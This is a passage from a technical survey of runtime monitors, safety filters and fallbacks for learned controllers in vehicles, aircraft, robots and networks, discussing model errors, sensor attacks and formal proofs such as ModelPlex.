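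A monitor may also need to estimate a person's intentions. In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, Hu (2026) simulates a car and a person crossing the road. The person may be on foot or on a Segway, and may be heading for any of nine places. The car updates the probability of each possibility as the person moves. Its safety filter then guards only against movements that fit the possibilities still above a probability threshold. For whether the person is on foot or on a Segway, that threshold is 20%.

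Hu tested the filter against an opponent trained to cause failures. The opponent's movements kept the car's probabilities nearly equal, so the car could not identify the opponent in time. These movements kept the theorem's δ small. The car still stayed safe in 94.3% of 1,000 runs and completed its task in 99.8%. With a filter that ignored what the car could infer, it stayed safe in 77.7% and completed its task in 37.6%.

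Hu then ran 20,000 simulations from random starting states, using a slightly stricter version of the filter, and 438 ended in failure. From this, a statistical test gives a safety probability of at least 97.34%, with 99.999% confidence. Most of the failures came from the car's wrong picture of what the person might do. In 475 runs, the person made a movement that the car had ruled out, and 338 of these runs (71%) ended in failure, compared with 100 of the other 19,525 (0.5%).

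Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict from the starting state whether the car's inference would fail, and excluded the states it flagged, which made up just under 5% of a test set. In 20,000 new runs from the remaining states, 107 failed, and the certified probability rose to 99.21%. The inference was still wrong in 101 of the 107 failures.

These percentages hold for one fixed opponent, so they have the same weakness as intervals calibrated on one controller. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures than the trained opponent, which is plausible but not part of the theorem. The method also assumes that the filter's corrections don't change the distribution of runs, and Hu accepts that this may be false when people react strongly to the car.

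### Cameras on a runway

A common test case for learned perception is an aircraft that taxis by camera. A neural network takes an image from a wing-mounted camera and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle. A simple controller then steers the aircraft back towards the line.

He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, tested such a system in a flight simulator. They counted a run as successful if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet of the centreline. The success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Early in the morning the images were darker than those in the training data, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's own shadow was in the picture. Dirt on the lens was harmless in many parts of the image but caused a high risk of failure in others, especially near the horizon and the front wheel.

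The researchers used these findings to design a monitor that detects blocked areas of the image and compares them with a map of the sensitive regions. It can switch to a fallback, such as stopping the aircraft and calling a remote operator. Because the monitor accounts for where the dirt is, it doesn't have to reject every image with a spot on it.

Other checks in the same monitor use the network's own estimates. One raises an alarm if the heading is more than 10° off and doesn't return to within 8° in about ten seconds. If the network wrongly reports a heading close to zero, the check will pass whatever direction the aircraft is going. An independent source such as GPS could expose the error. He and colleagues' design allows for such sources, but their case study did not include GPS.

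*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found a systematic cause of error in TaxiNet, a similar system. The camera is on the aircraft's right wing, so it captures more of the runway when the aircraft is on one side of the centreline than on the other. In some positions the network's errors were unusually large, and one simulated aircraft steered off the runway.

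Researchers have accounted for these errors in proofs in different ways. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models how often the network is wrong and calculates the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway or turns too far. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) allows the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and finds the conditions they would have to meet for the system to be safe. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) divides the aircraft's position into five ranges and its heading into three, then restricts the aircraft's actions using a statistically calibrated set of possible states.

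Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, consider an attacker who alters the camera image slightly to mislead the network. Their safety filter works in three steps:

1. A verification program calculates the highest and lowest estimates the network could give for any image within the attacker's reach of the one received.
2. The filter widens this range by the network's normal error, which gives a box that contains the true state.
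3. The filter accepts a steering command if it keeps the aircraft recoverable from every state in the box, whatever disturbance the model allows. Otherwise it chooses the command with the best worst case.

In the test, the aircraft taxied at 5 m/s on a runway that extended 10 m either side of the centreline. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.021 on the network's input scale. The attack steered the aircraft off the runway without the filter, but with it the aircraft stayed on, as did all 100,000 simulated paths consistent with the calculated boxes. Each decision took about 0.032 s, well within the 0.1 s between commands.

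For a few metres along the runway, the box extended beyond the runway's edge, so some of the possible states were already unsafe. The filter commanded the sharpest possible right turn, which was correct for every possible state near that edge, and the true state was still recoverable. The theorem requires a single turn direction that is correct for all such states. If the aircraft could be near either edge, there would be no such direction. The theorem also requires the box to be small enough compared with the safe region, which the filter has to check during operation.

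The comparison with other filters used a simpler, one-variable system. One barrier-function filter used the same maximum error everywhere and was needlessly cautious where the sensor was accurate. Another adjusted its margin during the run and broke the safety limit. Rober and colleagues' filter stayed safe because it calculated the possible error separately for each measurement.

The weakest assumption is in the second step. Network verification establishes how much the estimate can vary among similar images, but not whether any of those estimates matches the aircraft's position. That depends on the normal error, which engineers measure after training. Results from He et al. suggest that an error measured on late-morning images would be too small at 3 p.m. The box could then exclude the true state even without an attacker.

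### Sensors under an attacker's control

Rober and colleagues limit the size of the attack but let it affect every pixel. An attacker may instead control a few sensors and make them report anything. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) examines this case for a mobile-phone network in which a learned controller balances the load between cells, the areas that individual antennas serve. An attacker can buy phones and control the measurements they send, but can't alter the measurements that come from counters inside the base stations.

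To tolerate q corrupted sensors, the monitor needs 2q + 1 sensors that all measure the same thing. If it has only two distance sensors and they disagree, it can't determine which one is corrupted. If it has three, it can use the reading that two of them agree on, provided no more than one is corrupted.

Sensors in a network measure different things, and a cell's load affects its neighbours over time. The condition therefore concerns what the monitor can work out from a series of measurements. Let Hx be the safety-relevant output, meaning the part of the state x on which the safety rule depends. To tolerate q corrupted channels (a channel is one measured quantity), the system must satisfy:

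**After the removal of any 2q channels, the remaining ones still determine Hx.**

To see why this is enough, suppose two states each explain the measurements if at most q channels are wrong. Setting aside the channels that would be wrong in either case removes at most 2q, and both states fit the readings from all the others. By the condition, those readings determine Hx, so the two states have the same Hx and the monitor makes the same decision for both. Al-Eryani proves that the condition is also necessary if the monitor must keep the system safe without interrupting the learned controller unnecessarily, and if the controller can bring the system into the states that the remaining sensors can't distinguish. The equivalence holds for measurements without noise.

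Earlier work on secure estimation aimed to recover the whole state, but a monitor only has to detect whether the system is near the safety limit. How much this helps depends on the safety rule. Al-Eryani calculated how many corrupted channels a ring of six cells could tolerate, with six channels from phones and two from base stations.

| What the safety rule limits | Corrupted channels tolerated |
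|---|---|
| The load of every cell | 1 |
| The load of three cells, either adjacent or alternating | 1 |
| The load of one cell, or of two on opposite sides of the ring | 2 |
| The total load | 3 |

An operator shouldn't choose the rule because of where it ranks in this table. A limit on total load tolerates more corruption partly because it doesn't rule out an overload in a single cell, which may be the failure the operator cares about.

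Trusted sensors can help much more. With three base-station counters instead of two, the counters alone determine the whole state of this ring, so the monitor can ignore the phones, even if all six phone channels are corrupted at once. The counters' positions also matter. In one comparison, the monitor tolerated more corruption with two adjacent counters than with two placed far apart, though Al-Eryani warns that this result may not hold for other networks.

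If the condition fails, the monitor can still protect the system by switching to the fallback whenever any state consistent with the measurements is too close to the limit. It then can't miss a dangerous state, as long as the model is right and no more than q channels are corrupted. But an attacker who can make a safe state look dangerous can force the switch, so the network loses the benefit of the learned controller. The fallback needs separate protection if it relies on the same measurements.

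Noise also reduces the time the learned controller can stay in charge. In one example, the controller should be free to act up to a load deviation of 0.20, and the monitor switches at 0.30. The possible states must therefore differ by at most 0.10 in their safety-relevant output. Total measurement noise above about 0.046 over the observation period makes this difference too large, and the monitor may interrupt the controller while the load is still acceptable.

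Tiny errors in a model can also lead engineers to overestimate how many corrupted channels a system tolerates. Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 samples from a system that tolerated one. The fitted model differed from the true one by about 0.14%, but a standard test on it gave a tolerance of three. Some sets of sensors could not detect certain changes of state in the true system, but in the fitted model those changes produced a tiny signal that the test counted as detectable, although any real noise would hide it. Requiring a minimum signal strength gave the correct answer of one.

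An attacker may not need to falsify any data, because owners of many phones can create real traffic, which every sensor reports correctly. In a simulation of this case, the network stayed safe with up to 2 extra sessions per period but not with 5. The monitor had the true state and switched to the fallback when it should have, but the fallback could not reduce the load fast enough.

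## When the controlled system or the fallback departs from the model

Even with perfect sensors, a monitor can permit an unsafe command if the car doesn't move as the model predicts. Suppose the braking monitor has the exact distance and speed, but the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of the 6 m/s² the model assumes. At 20 m/s, the monitor lets the car accelerate when the obstacle is 36.01 m away, which leaves 34.00 m for braking. The car needs 51.0 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 11.7 m/s (42 km/h).

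For a car that starts to brake at speed u, the monitor has reserved only u²/(2b_model) metres, which gives

**impact speed = u √(1 − b_real/b_model)**

Small modeling errors can have disproportionately large effects. If the brakes are 1% weaker than the model assumes, the car reaches the obstacle at about 2 m/s, which is 10% of its speed when braking began.

A monitor designed for braking at 4 m/s² would require 53.0 m before permitting acceleration. On a dry road this is needlessly cautious, because a car that accelerated at the last permitted moment would stop 17 m short. If a bend limits the view to 36 m, a monitor designed for 6 m/s² lets the car accelerate up to 20 m/s, while one designed for 4 m/s² stops it accelerating at 16.4 m/s. Engineers similarly make a monitor more restrictive whenever they widen its model to cover more possible behaviour.

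### Errors with a known limit

Assuming the weakest possible brakes works for this car because if it brakes harder than expected, it stops sooner. Wrong assumptions are riskier for steering. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) describes a safety filter that takes tyre grip as an input and has to keep a vehicle inside a corridor. The researchers varied the real and assumed grip separately and ran 30 trials for each of 81 combinations. Every trial succeeded when the two values matched, and errors of up to about 0.10 did no harm.

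At a real grip of 0.92, however, the vehicle left the corridor in 43% of trials when the filter assumed 0.20 too much grip, and in 40% when it assumed 0.20 too little. With an error of 0.30 in either direction, about 90% of trials failed. A filter that assumes too much grip intervenes too little, while one that assumes too little intervenes often, and its cautious commands can themselves take the vehicle out of the corridor. Engineers therefore can't always ensure safety by assuming the lowest plausible grip, and need a proof that covers the whole range of values.

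For a barrier function, they can do this by keeping part of the safety margin in reserve. If F(x, u) is the next state that the model predicts and h is the margin, the filter in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) accepts a command only if

**h(F(x, u)) − c ≥ (1 − γ) h(x)**

Here c is the reserve and γ is the largest fraction of the margin that the system may lose in one step. If the real margin after the step is never more than c below the predicted one, it is at least (1 − γ)h(x), which cannot be negative. The proof now needs a limit on the model's error instead of an exact model. It also needs some command to satisfy the stricter condition at every step.

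The second requirement can fail even if the limit on the error is right. If the earlier spacecraft has only 80% of its rated thrust, 0.1 s of full braking at 4 m/s reduces its margin h = 2d − v² by 0.16 instead of keeping it constant. With c = 0.16 and γ = 0.1, full braking satisfies the condition only if h is at least 1.6, which at this speed means a distance of at least 8.8 m.

If the spacecraft is exactly 8.8 m away, the filter commands full braking, the margin falls to 1.44, and at the next step no command qualifies. Even if the spacecraft keeps braking fully, it needs 10 m to stop, so it hits the object at 1.4 m/s. The reserve was large enough for the error in each step, but the margin function was still based on more thrust than the spacecraft had. Engineers would have to derive a new margin function from the weaker thrust, such as h = 1.6d − v².

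### Probabilities estimated from data

A risk-limiting shield depends on probabilities that engineers usually have to estimate. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, replaces each estimate with a range. The opponent in the shield's game then picks the worst probabilities in those ranges.

In the earlier example, a robot could avoid two of three hazards and had to keep its total risk below 20%. Suppose engineers test a hazard 1,000 times and the robot crashes 100 times. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8.2% to 12.0%, so the shield has to use 12.0%. At that rate, taking even one avoidable hazard would exceed the limit, so the shield blocks both. If the robot crashes 2,000 times in 20,000 tests, the upper end falls to 10.4%. The total risk with one avoidable hazard is then 19.8%, so the extra data lets the shield permit one and restores some of the robot's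 performance.

The shield also keeps a risk budget, which starts at the permitted probability of a violation. Before each action, the controller must divide the remaining budget among the possible next states, and the expected worst-case total may not exceed what is left. This avoids the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues. In their left-right example, a controller designed to act recklessly on the left assigns the whole budget to the left in advance, and the shield then forbids reckless actions on the right. The shield can permit every safe controller because it receives the budget division as well as the action, but an existing controller that outputs only actions needs an extra component to divide the budget.

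The safety guarantee holds if every true probability is within its range, which was at least 95% likely in the experiments. No amount of data can show that an event is impossible. For example, an event with a probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of never occurring in 1,000 tests. The method therefore assumes either that engineers know every possible next state or that every possible event has at least a stated minimum probability.

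In simulated tests, shields built from plain estimates often missed the required safety level when there was little data. Shields built from ranges met it, but earned lower rewards until they had more samples. In one version of Pacman, the ranges were at first too wide for the researchers to construct a shield. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds, so the theorem is stronger evidence than the tests. The researchers also assumed they could try every action in a simulator beforehand. Trying every action on a real road would be dangerous, and a simulator's model may also be wrong.

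In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) collect the data while the controller is learning. They assume that engineers know which states can follow each action, but not how likely each one is. Every 1,000 episodes, the program updates its estimates and computes a new shield.

At the start, a cautious shield blocks actions it has no data on, so the program can't find out that they are safe. The researchers therefore let the controller ignore the shield on 5% of steps and choose at random from all actions. This exploration improves the model, but it means there is no guarantee during the learning period.

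In one test, the agent had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. The table gives average results for the final controllers over 100 repetitions.

| Shield | Unsafe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 30.35 |
| Computed from the true probabilities | 4.5% | 19.86 |
| Learned during operation | 3.9% | 8.27 |

The learned shield was about as safe as the one with the true model, but the agent using it earned less than half the reward. In an aircraft test, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe, although the shield was supposed to permit only actions with at most a 5% risk whenever such actions existed. The ranges were narrower for states the agent had visited often, so a familiar, imperfect route could look safer than an unexplored alternative.

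Safety also depended on how many steps the shield looked ahead. In a test with a safe road and a risky one, each 100 steps long, shields that looked at most 75 steps ahead let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. No episodes were unsafe when the shield looked 100 steps ahead.

### Several models at once

Engineers may instead have a short list of models and not know which is right. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) prove a controller safe for each model on the list. During operation, the system drops any model that its observations contradict and takes only actions that are safe under all the remaining models.

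For the braking car, the list might contain a dry road with braking of 6 m/s² and a wet road with 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car at first needs 53.0 m. If it brakes hard and slows at 6 m/s², the system drops the wet-road model and the required distance falls to 36.0 m. Gentle braking would fit both models and so rule out neither, so a second version of the algorithm gives priority to safe actions whose results would rule out a model.

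The theorem guarantees that the system never becomes unsafe if one model on the original list is accurate and there is always an action that is safe under every remaining model. This holds because observations never contradict the accurate model, so it stays on the list and keeps restricting the actions.

In simulations of adaptive cruise control, an unknown factor changed the effect of every acceleration command. The algorithm had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method, which has no guarantee when its model is wrong, had 204. The correct factor was among the candidates, so the experiment confirms the theorem but doesn't test its main assumption.

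That assumption can easily fail on a real road. Suppose the car brakes hard on a dry stretch, drops the wet-road model and then reaches a wet stretch. Neither model was accurate for the whole journey, and the car can again hit an obstacle at 11.7 m/s. Engineers could add a third model in which braking may vary between 4 and 6 m/s² at any time. But no braking test with a result in that range would rule this model out, so the car would always need 53.0 m.

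On ice, where the car might brake at only 1 m/s², observation would contradict both of the original models and leave the list of models empty. The algorithm as printed would then permit every action, because it permits any action that is safe under all the remaining models, and none remain. A real system needs a separate rule for this case, such as switching to the fallback.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) replaces the list with continuous ranges. A single proof represents the bounds on the unknown quantities as symbols, and the system tightens them as it collects data. The condition that the proof preserves must be monotonic in each bound. For the car, raising the lower bound on braking from 4 to 5 m/s² reduces the stopping distance, so a car that was safe under the old bound remains safe under the new one. The proof still assumes that the bounds are correct, and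 a bound learned on a dry road may not hold after rain.

### Tests with the wrong mass or friction

A monitor can sometimes keep a system safe even when the system no longer matches the model used in the safety proof. *Learning When to Act* tested this with the controllers that choose how long to wait between commands. It changed the masses in the simulation but kept the monitor, the fallback and the learned controller the same.

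A pendulum with 0.7 times its nominal mass swings faster than the monitor predicts. The monitor intervened on 30.5% of steps on average, but the pendulum remained stable in all 100 episodes. The intervention rate varied between episodes, with a standard deviation of 24.8 percentage points, because episodes that began near the upright position needed few interventions while others triggered the monitor repeatedly. The average wait between commands fell from 0.396 to 0.246 seconds. With 1.3 times the nominal mass, the monitor intervened on only 5.0% of steps.

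The size of the safety margin probably explains much of the difference between systems. The pendulum's monitor intervenes only 1.9° before the fallback would reach the limit of its motor. A simulated two-dimensional quadcopter had a 9° margin, and its monitor intervened on at most 0.2% of steps with either changed mass. Varying the mass by up to 40% during training also reduced interventions for the light pendulum from 30.5% of steps to none.

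The fallback's proof covers only the nominal mass, so the light pendulum's stability has been shown by experiment, not proved. A hundred episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested a learned filter with less friction than in its training data. At a friction of 0.85 instead of 1.0, the planner alone was unsafe on 3 of 16 obstacle layouts, and the filtered system was unsafe on none. At 0.70, the planner alone was unsafe on 7 layouts and the filtered system on 1. The filter also raised the number of layouts on which the vehicle reached its goal from 10 to 13 at 0.85 and from 6 to 11 at 0.70.

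When this filter can't satisfy all its conditions, it can relax some of them, but never the actuator limits. It did so on 0.16% of steps at normal friction and on 1.0% to 1.4% at reduced friction. The results are promising, but with only 16 layouts, even the larger safety difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

### Flight tests on an F-16

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. The aircraft, the X-62 VISTA, is an F-16 modified for testing flight software. It flew five times in September 2024 with a human pilot in place of the learned controller, and the pilot deliberately tried to break the safety limits.

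The monitor's model leaves out much of how a real F-16 flies. It has no wind and no equation for airspeed, and it treats the aircraft as a point mass whose nose always points where it is going. In the model, the roll rate and the load factor (the force the pilot feels, in multiples of gravity) approach their commanded values smoothly, without overshooting.

The fallback is a level 180° turn. The monitor simulates this turn from the current state and calculates h, a measure of how close the aircraft would come to a limit. It then mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's:

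**command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × fallback, where λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0**

The constant β determines how late the monitor starts to intervene. Far from every limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies the aircraft. At the edge of the recoverable set, h is zero and λ is one, so the fallback has full control. In the model, the aircraft therefore never leaves the recoverable set.

The tests covered 14 scenarios. In one, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both limits. In others, it had to stay out of a closed airspace, and sometimes also above an altitude floor and within a load limit. The monitor kept the aircraft within the altitude and airspace limits, in one case through ten minutes of repeated attempts to break them.

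The measured load factor, however, exceeded its limits in flight by fractions of a g. The monitor kept the commanded load factor between 0.2 and 4 g, which is enough in the model because the load factor there never overshoots the command. The real actuators are more complicated than the model, as Singletary and colleagues explain, and a larger margin or a better actuator model could prevent these violations. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes and write that the monitor ensured the prescribed limits in every test, but they also discuss the minor violations.

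The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, mainly because λ kept rising and falling under the mixing rule. The researchers accepted the bobbing to leave the pilot more control.

In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which a model without an equation for airspeed can't predict. This could matter for safety because an aircraft that had slowed too far might be unable to fly the fallback turn on which the monitor's calculation depends. In one test the aircraft banked to 75°. A level turn at that angle takes about 3.9 g, and a wing needs almost twice its normal stalling speed to produce that much lift. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

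They also argue that theory from robotics can extend guarantees from simplified models to full ones. That would require a limit on how much the two models differ. The flights are good evidence that the method can work on a fast aircraft, but 14 scenarios can't establish such a limit.

### When the fallback is wrong

The F-16 theorem assumes that the aircraft remains safe after it completes the turn. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues point out in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* that many Simplex designs similarly take the fallback and its recoverable set as given, because verifying them is difficult. Without that verification, a design loses its guarantee, however carefully its developers have verified the switch.

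One of their examples has two connected water tanks. A controller adds water to the left tank, and water drains constantly from the right one. Neither tank may rise above 0.8 m, and if the right tank falls below 0.12 m, it must reach 0.3 m within 30 time units. Shutting off the water would prevent an overflow but let the right tank run dry, so the fallback they verify checks the levels at regular intervals and opens or closes the inflow as needed.

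Maderbacher and colleagues compute every state that this fallback can reach from a small set of starting states and check that none breaks the rules. The resulting recoverable set is often too small. When the learned controller's action would take the system outside it, a program tries to prove that the fallback would also obey the rules from the new states, and adds them to the set if it succeeds. This makes the monitor less restrictive without relying on an unproved fallback, though every proof still depends on the model of the tanks.

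A response that is safe in most situations can be wrong in others. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). Cruise told the US road-safety regulator in its recall report that after some collisions its software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. The consultancy Exponent, which investigated the crash, found that the software had misclassified the taxi's collision with the pedestrian as a side impact.

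Pulling over is usually better than blocking a lane of traffic, so an engineer could reasonably have chosen it as a fallback. A proof that the manoeuvre avoids other vehicles and stays on the road would not have revealed the danger to a person under the car unless the model included such a person. Staying in place isn't always right either, for example on a railway crossing. A car therefore needs more than one fallback, and the rule that chooses between them is as critical to safety as the fallbacks themselves.

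A fallback can also fail because the computer runs it too slowly. One experiment in *Learning When to Act* used a simulated three-dimensional quadcopter whose fallback held each command for 0.04 seconds. In the simplified model, the fallback stops being stable when commands are held for about 0.037 seconds. Small deviations could therefore grow by about 19% per step, or almost sixfold in 0.4 seconds.

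The researchers chose this case to see how the learned controller would perform without a valid certificate. The monitor never intervened, even with the mass changed by 30%, so the fallback never took control of the quadcopter. Someone who looked only at these good results could have concluded that the fallback worked.

If a learned fallback is unreliable, a monitor that intervenes more often can make the system less safe. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) compared five learned filters, each with its own learned fallback. Without a filter, the controller broke the safety rule in 46% of 50 trials. The filters reduced this to between 2% and 22%. The worst filter was too cautious and switched to its fallback too often.

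### Monitors that share a world model with the controller

Engineers often have no equations for a task such as a robot arm moving soft objects in front of a camera. They may instead use a world model, a neural network that learns from data to predict the result of each action. A planner can use these predictions to choose actions, and a monitor can use them to reject dangerous ones.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) examines safety filters whose monitor and fallback both learn entirely from futures that a world model predicts. When a situation differed too much from the training data, the model predicted impossible futures. In one case, the robot jumped from a dangerous position straight to a safe one. Filters trained on such predictions missed new kinds of failure and even some known ones. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes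 the same problem. An optimistic model predicts a harmless result for an unsafe action, so the filter intervenes too late.

The danger is greater if the planner uses the same model as the monitor. Suppose a world model wrongly predicts that 1% of dangerous actions are safe. If a separate monitor also missed 1% of them, and its errors were independent of the planner's, one dangerous action in 10,000 would get past both. With a shared model, one in 100 does. Even that figure may be too low, because planners search for actions with good predicted results. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a search can favour actions about which the model is too optimistic. A monitor with the same model would wrongly accept those actions.

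Sharing a world model with the planner can also hide information from the monitor. World models compress camera images into a short list of numbers. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state may produce the same numbers, so the filter has to treat them alike. This is the δ = 0 case in Wan and colleagues' theorem. Adding a safety classifier to a finished world model can't recover what the compression has discarded. Developers can instead include examples of safe and unsafe states when they train the world model, but the monitor and the planner may still share the model's other errors.

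The repair in *When World Models Lie* compares the model's predictions with what happens next. It uses recent errors to compute a range of possible states, and the filter acts on the worst state in that range. This makes the monitor more cautious after the model has been wrong, but the first bad prediction in a new situation may come before the range has grown. A monitor that used its own distance sensor and a braking formula would not share the world model's errors, but it would protect only against the hazards the formula describes, such as a collision, and not against a robot spilling what it carries.

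## Checking the assumptions while the system runs

When the car brakes fully for a tenth of a second on a wet road, its sensors measure a speed loss of 0.4 m/s instead of the 0.6 m/s that the model predicts. An assumption monitor looks for differences like this one to check whether the system model still fits the sensor measurements. It doesn't evaluate the learned controller's commands.

### Three checks from one proof

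Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive such checks from the safety proof itself. Engineers first prove a model safe in KeYmaera X, the prover that Selvaraj and colleagues applied to the braking car. The prover then turns the model into arithmetic conditions that a computer can check in every cycle, and this conversion has a proof too. Mitsch and Platzer distinguish three monitors:

- The model monitor compares the previous state, the command and the new state, and passes if the model allows that motion.
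- The controller monitor checks whether the safety proof covers the command that the controller now proposes.
- The prediction monitor checks whether the system will still be safe at the next cycle, whatever disturbance occurs within a stated limit.

Platzer compares ModelPlex monitors to Simplex monitors, but they also check the model and come with a proof that they check the right conditions.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives a small example of a controller monitor. A car has to keep its position p above zero, and its controller sets the velocity every T seconds. With a plus sign for values after the decision, the monitor's condition is

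**p⁺ = p and p + Tv⁺ > 0 and t⁺ = 0.**

The middle part means the car can't reach zero before the next decision. The other parts catch software errors by checking that the controller hasn't altered the recorded position and has reset its clock t.

For the braking car, the controller monitor is the familiar distance rule. After t seconds of full braking, the model monitor passes if

**v⁺ = v − 6t and d⁺ = d − vt + 3t².**

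Suppose a slope can add up to 0.2 m/s² to the car's acceleration. At 20 m/s, the minimum distance at which the prediction monitor can let the car accelerate then rises from 36.01 m to 36.08 m. This increase accounts for the slope during one cycle only. If the slope also weakens the braking afterwards, engineers have to include that in the safety proof.

The central theorem connects the proof to a real run. Let α be one cycle of the model, including both the decision and the motion. Let J be the condition that the safety proof preserves, such as d ≥ v²/(2b) for the car. If x stands for all the variables and x⁺ for their new values, the theorem is:

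**If J holds before the cycle and ⟨α⟩(x = x⁺) is true, then J holds after it.**

The formula ⟨α⟩(x = x⁺) means that at least one run of the model leads from the old values to the new ones. The safety proof shows that every run of the model starting where J holds also ends where J holds. The observed cycle matches one of those runs, so J also holds when the cycle ends. Since J implies safety, the real system is safe at that moment.

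The theorem replaces the assumption that the model always fits with a condition that a computer can check every cycle. But the theorem covers only cycles that have already passed the check, so the next cycle is guaranteed safe only if it also fits the model.

### Noisy sensors and imperfect actuators

An exact comparison would fail on a real car because no sensor is exact. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) therefore extends the method to systems whose true state the monitor can't observe. The monitor allows for imperfect actuators by accepting motion that could result from some effect within a stated distance of the command. It allows for noisy sensors by accepting measurements that could come from some true state within the sensor error.

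Because the sensor check is more lenient, the controller must preserve J for every true state that the measurement allows, and engineers have to prove in advance that it does. With that proof, J holds for the true state throughout if it holds at the start for every state allowed by the first measurement, the sensor error stays within its stated bound, and each pair of consecutive measurements passes the check.

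A monitor that compares only two measurements at a time can miss a slow drift. Suppose one aircraft measures the constant speed of another with an error of at most 0.1. Two readings within that error can differ by as much as 0.2, so the monitor has to accept any change up to that size. Several such changes in a row can add up to a large one.

Mitsch and Platzer address this with a running estimate. Readings of 0.45 and 0.55 together mean that the true speed is between 0.45 and 0.55. A third reading of 0.70 would require a speed of at least 0.60, so the monitor would raise an alarm, even though 0.70 is within 0.2 of the previous reading.

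In simulations with perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With noisy sensors, almost every step that a train's monitor accepted did fit the model, and 2% of the harmless steps set off false alarms. For a water tank, 6% of the accepted steps were real departures from the model, and 7% of the harmless steps set off alarms. A monitor that allows for sensor error has to accept some real departures because noise could explain them.

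### Checking only the controller

Engineers can also use the controller monitor alone. Lin, Mitsch and colleagues did this in *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) for a simulated racing car that a neural network steered between waypoints. They assumed that the model was accurate, or that a tolerance in the monitor covered any disturbance.

On an L-shaped track, the network kept the car close to the centre line, but the monitor still raised alarms. Some occurred because the car had just passed a waypoint and did not yet have a new one. Others occurred because the model leaves out wheel slip and the steering that corrects for it, so reasonable corrections looked like steering in the wrong direction. Without a model monitor, an error in the model can look like a mistake by the controller.

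Lin and colleagues added a second monitor that calculates every position the car could reach in the near future. The fallback now takes over only if the car might leave the track or hit something, which avoids many needless interventions. The combined system kept the car on the road on two other tracks where the network alone drove off. However, the short-term calculation depends on another simplified model, which leaves out tyre forces.

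The difference between the model and the real vehicle can be too large for any tolerance to cover. *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers* describes a proof for an off-road vehicle that took Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues several person-months. The proof treats the vehicle as a point that moves on flat ground and can change its steering instantly. In a simple simulation, a neural network reached more than 99% of feasible waypoints. The real vehicle responded more slowly and less accurately than the simulated one, so the team retrained the network in a more realistic simulator. After that, the network appeared to drive the real vehicle well.

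The verified monitor worked in the simple simulation, but the team could not yet use it on the vehicle because the vehicle didn't move as the proof assumed. A model monitor would probably have raised a correct alarm at the first bend, but the team would still have needed a new proof.

### Estimating confidence in each assumption

Sensors often give only indirect evidence about whether an assumption holds. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) therefore give each assumption its own monitor, which estimates the probability that the assumption holds. They calibrate these monitors on recorded runs so that when a monitor reports 80%, its assumption holds about 80% of the time. A formula then combines the estimates into a single confidence that the safety proof applies.

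The assumptions behind a safety proof can change during a run. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. While the vehicle detects no obstacle, the proof assumes that it hasn't missed one. Once it detects an obstacle, the proof instead assumes that the obstacle is real and the measured distance is accurate. The paper's printed formula swaps the conditions for missed and false detections, so a monitor that followed it would look for missed obstacles only after the vehicle had detected one.

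The simplest way to combine the confidence in two assumptions is to multiply the two values, which treats the assumptions as independent. If the confidence in each is 90%, the product is 81%. If those estimates are right, the true probability that both assumptions hold could be from 80% to 90%, depending on how their failures are related. For two assumptions, the accuracy of each estimate therefore matters more than whether the assumptions are independent.

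The safety proof also provides a useful inequality. Since the system is safe whenever all the assumptions hold,

**P(safe) ≥ P(all assumptions hold).**

If the combined confidence never exceeds the second probability by more than some error e, it can't overstate the chance of safety by more than e either.

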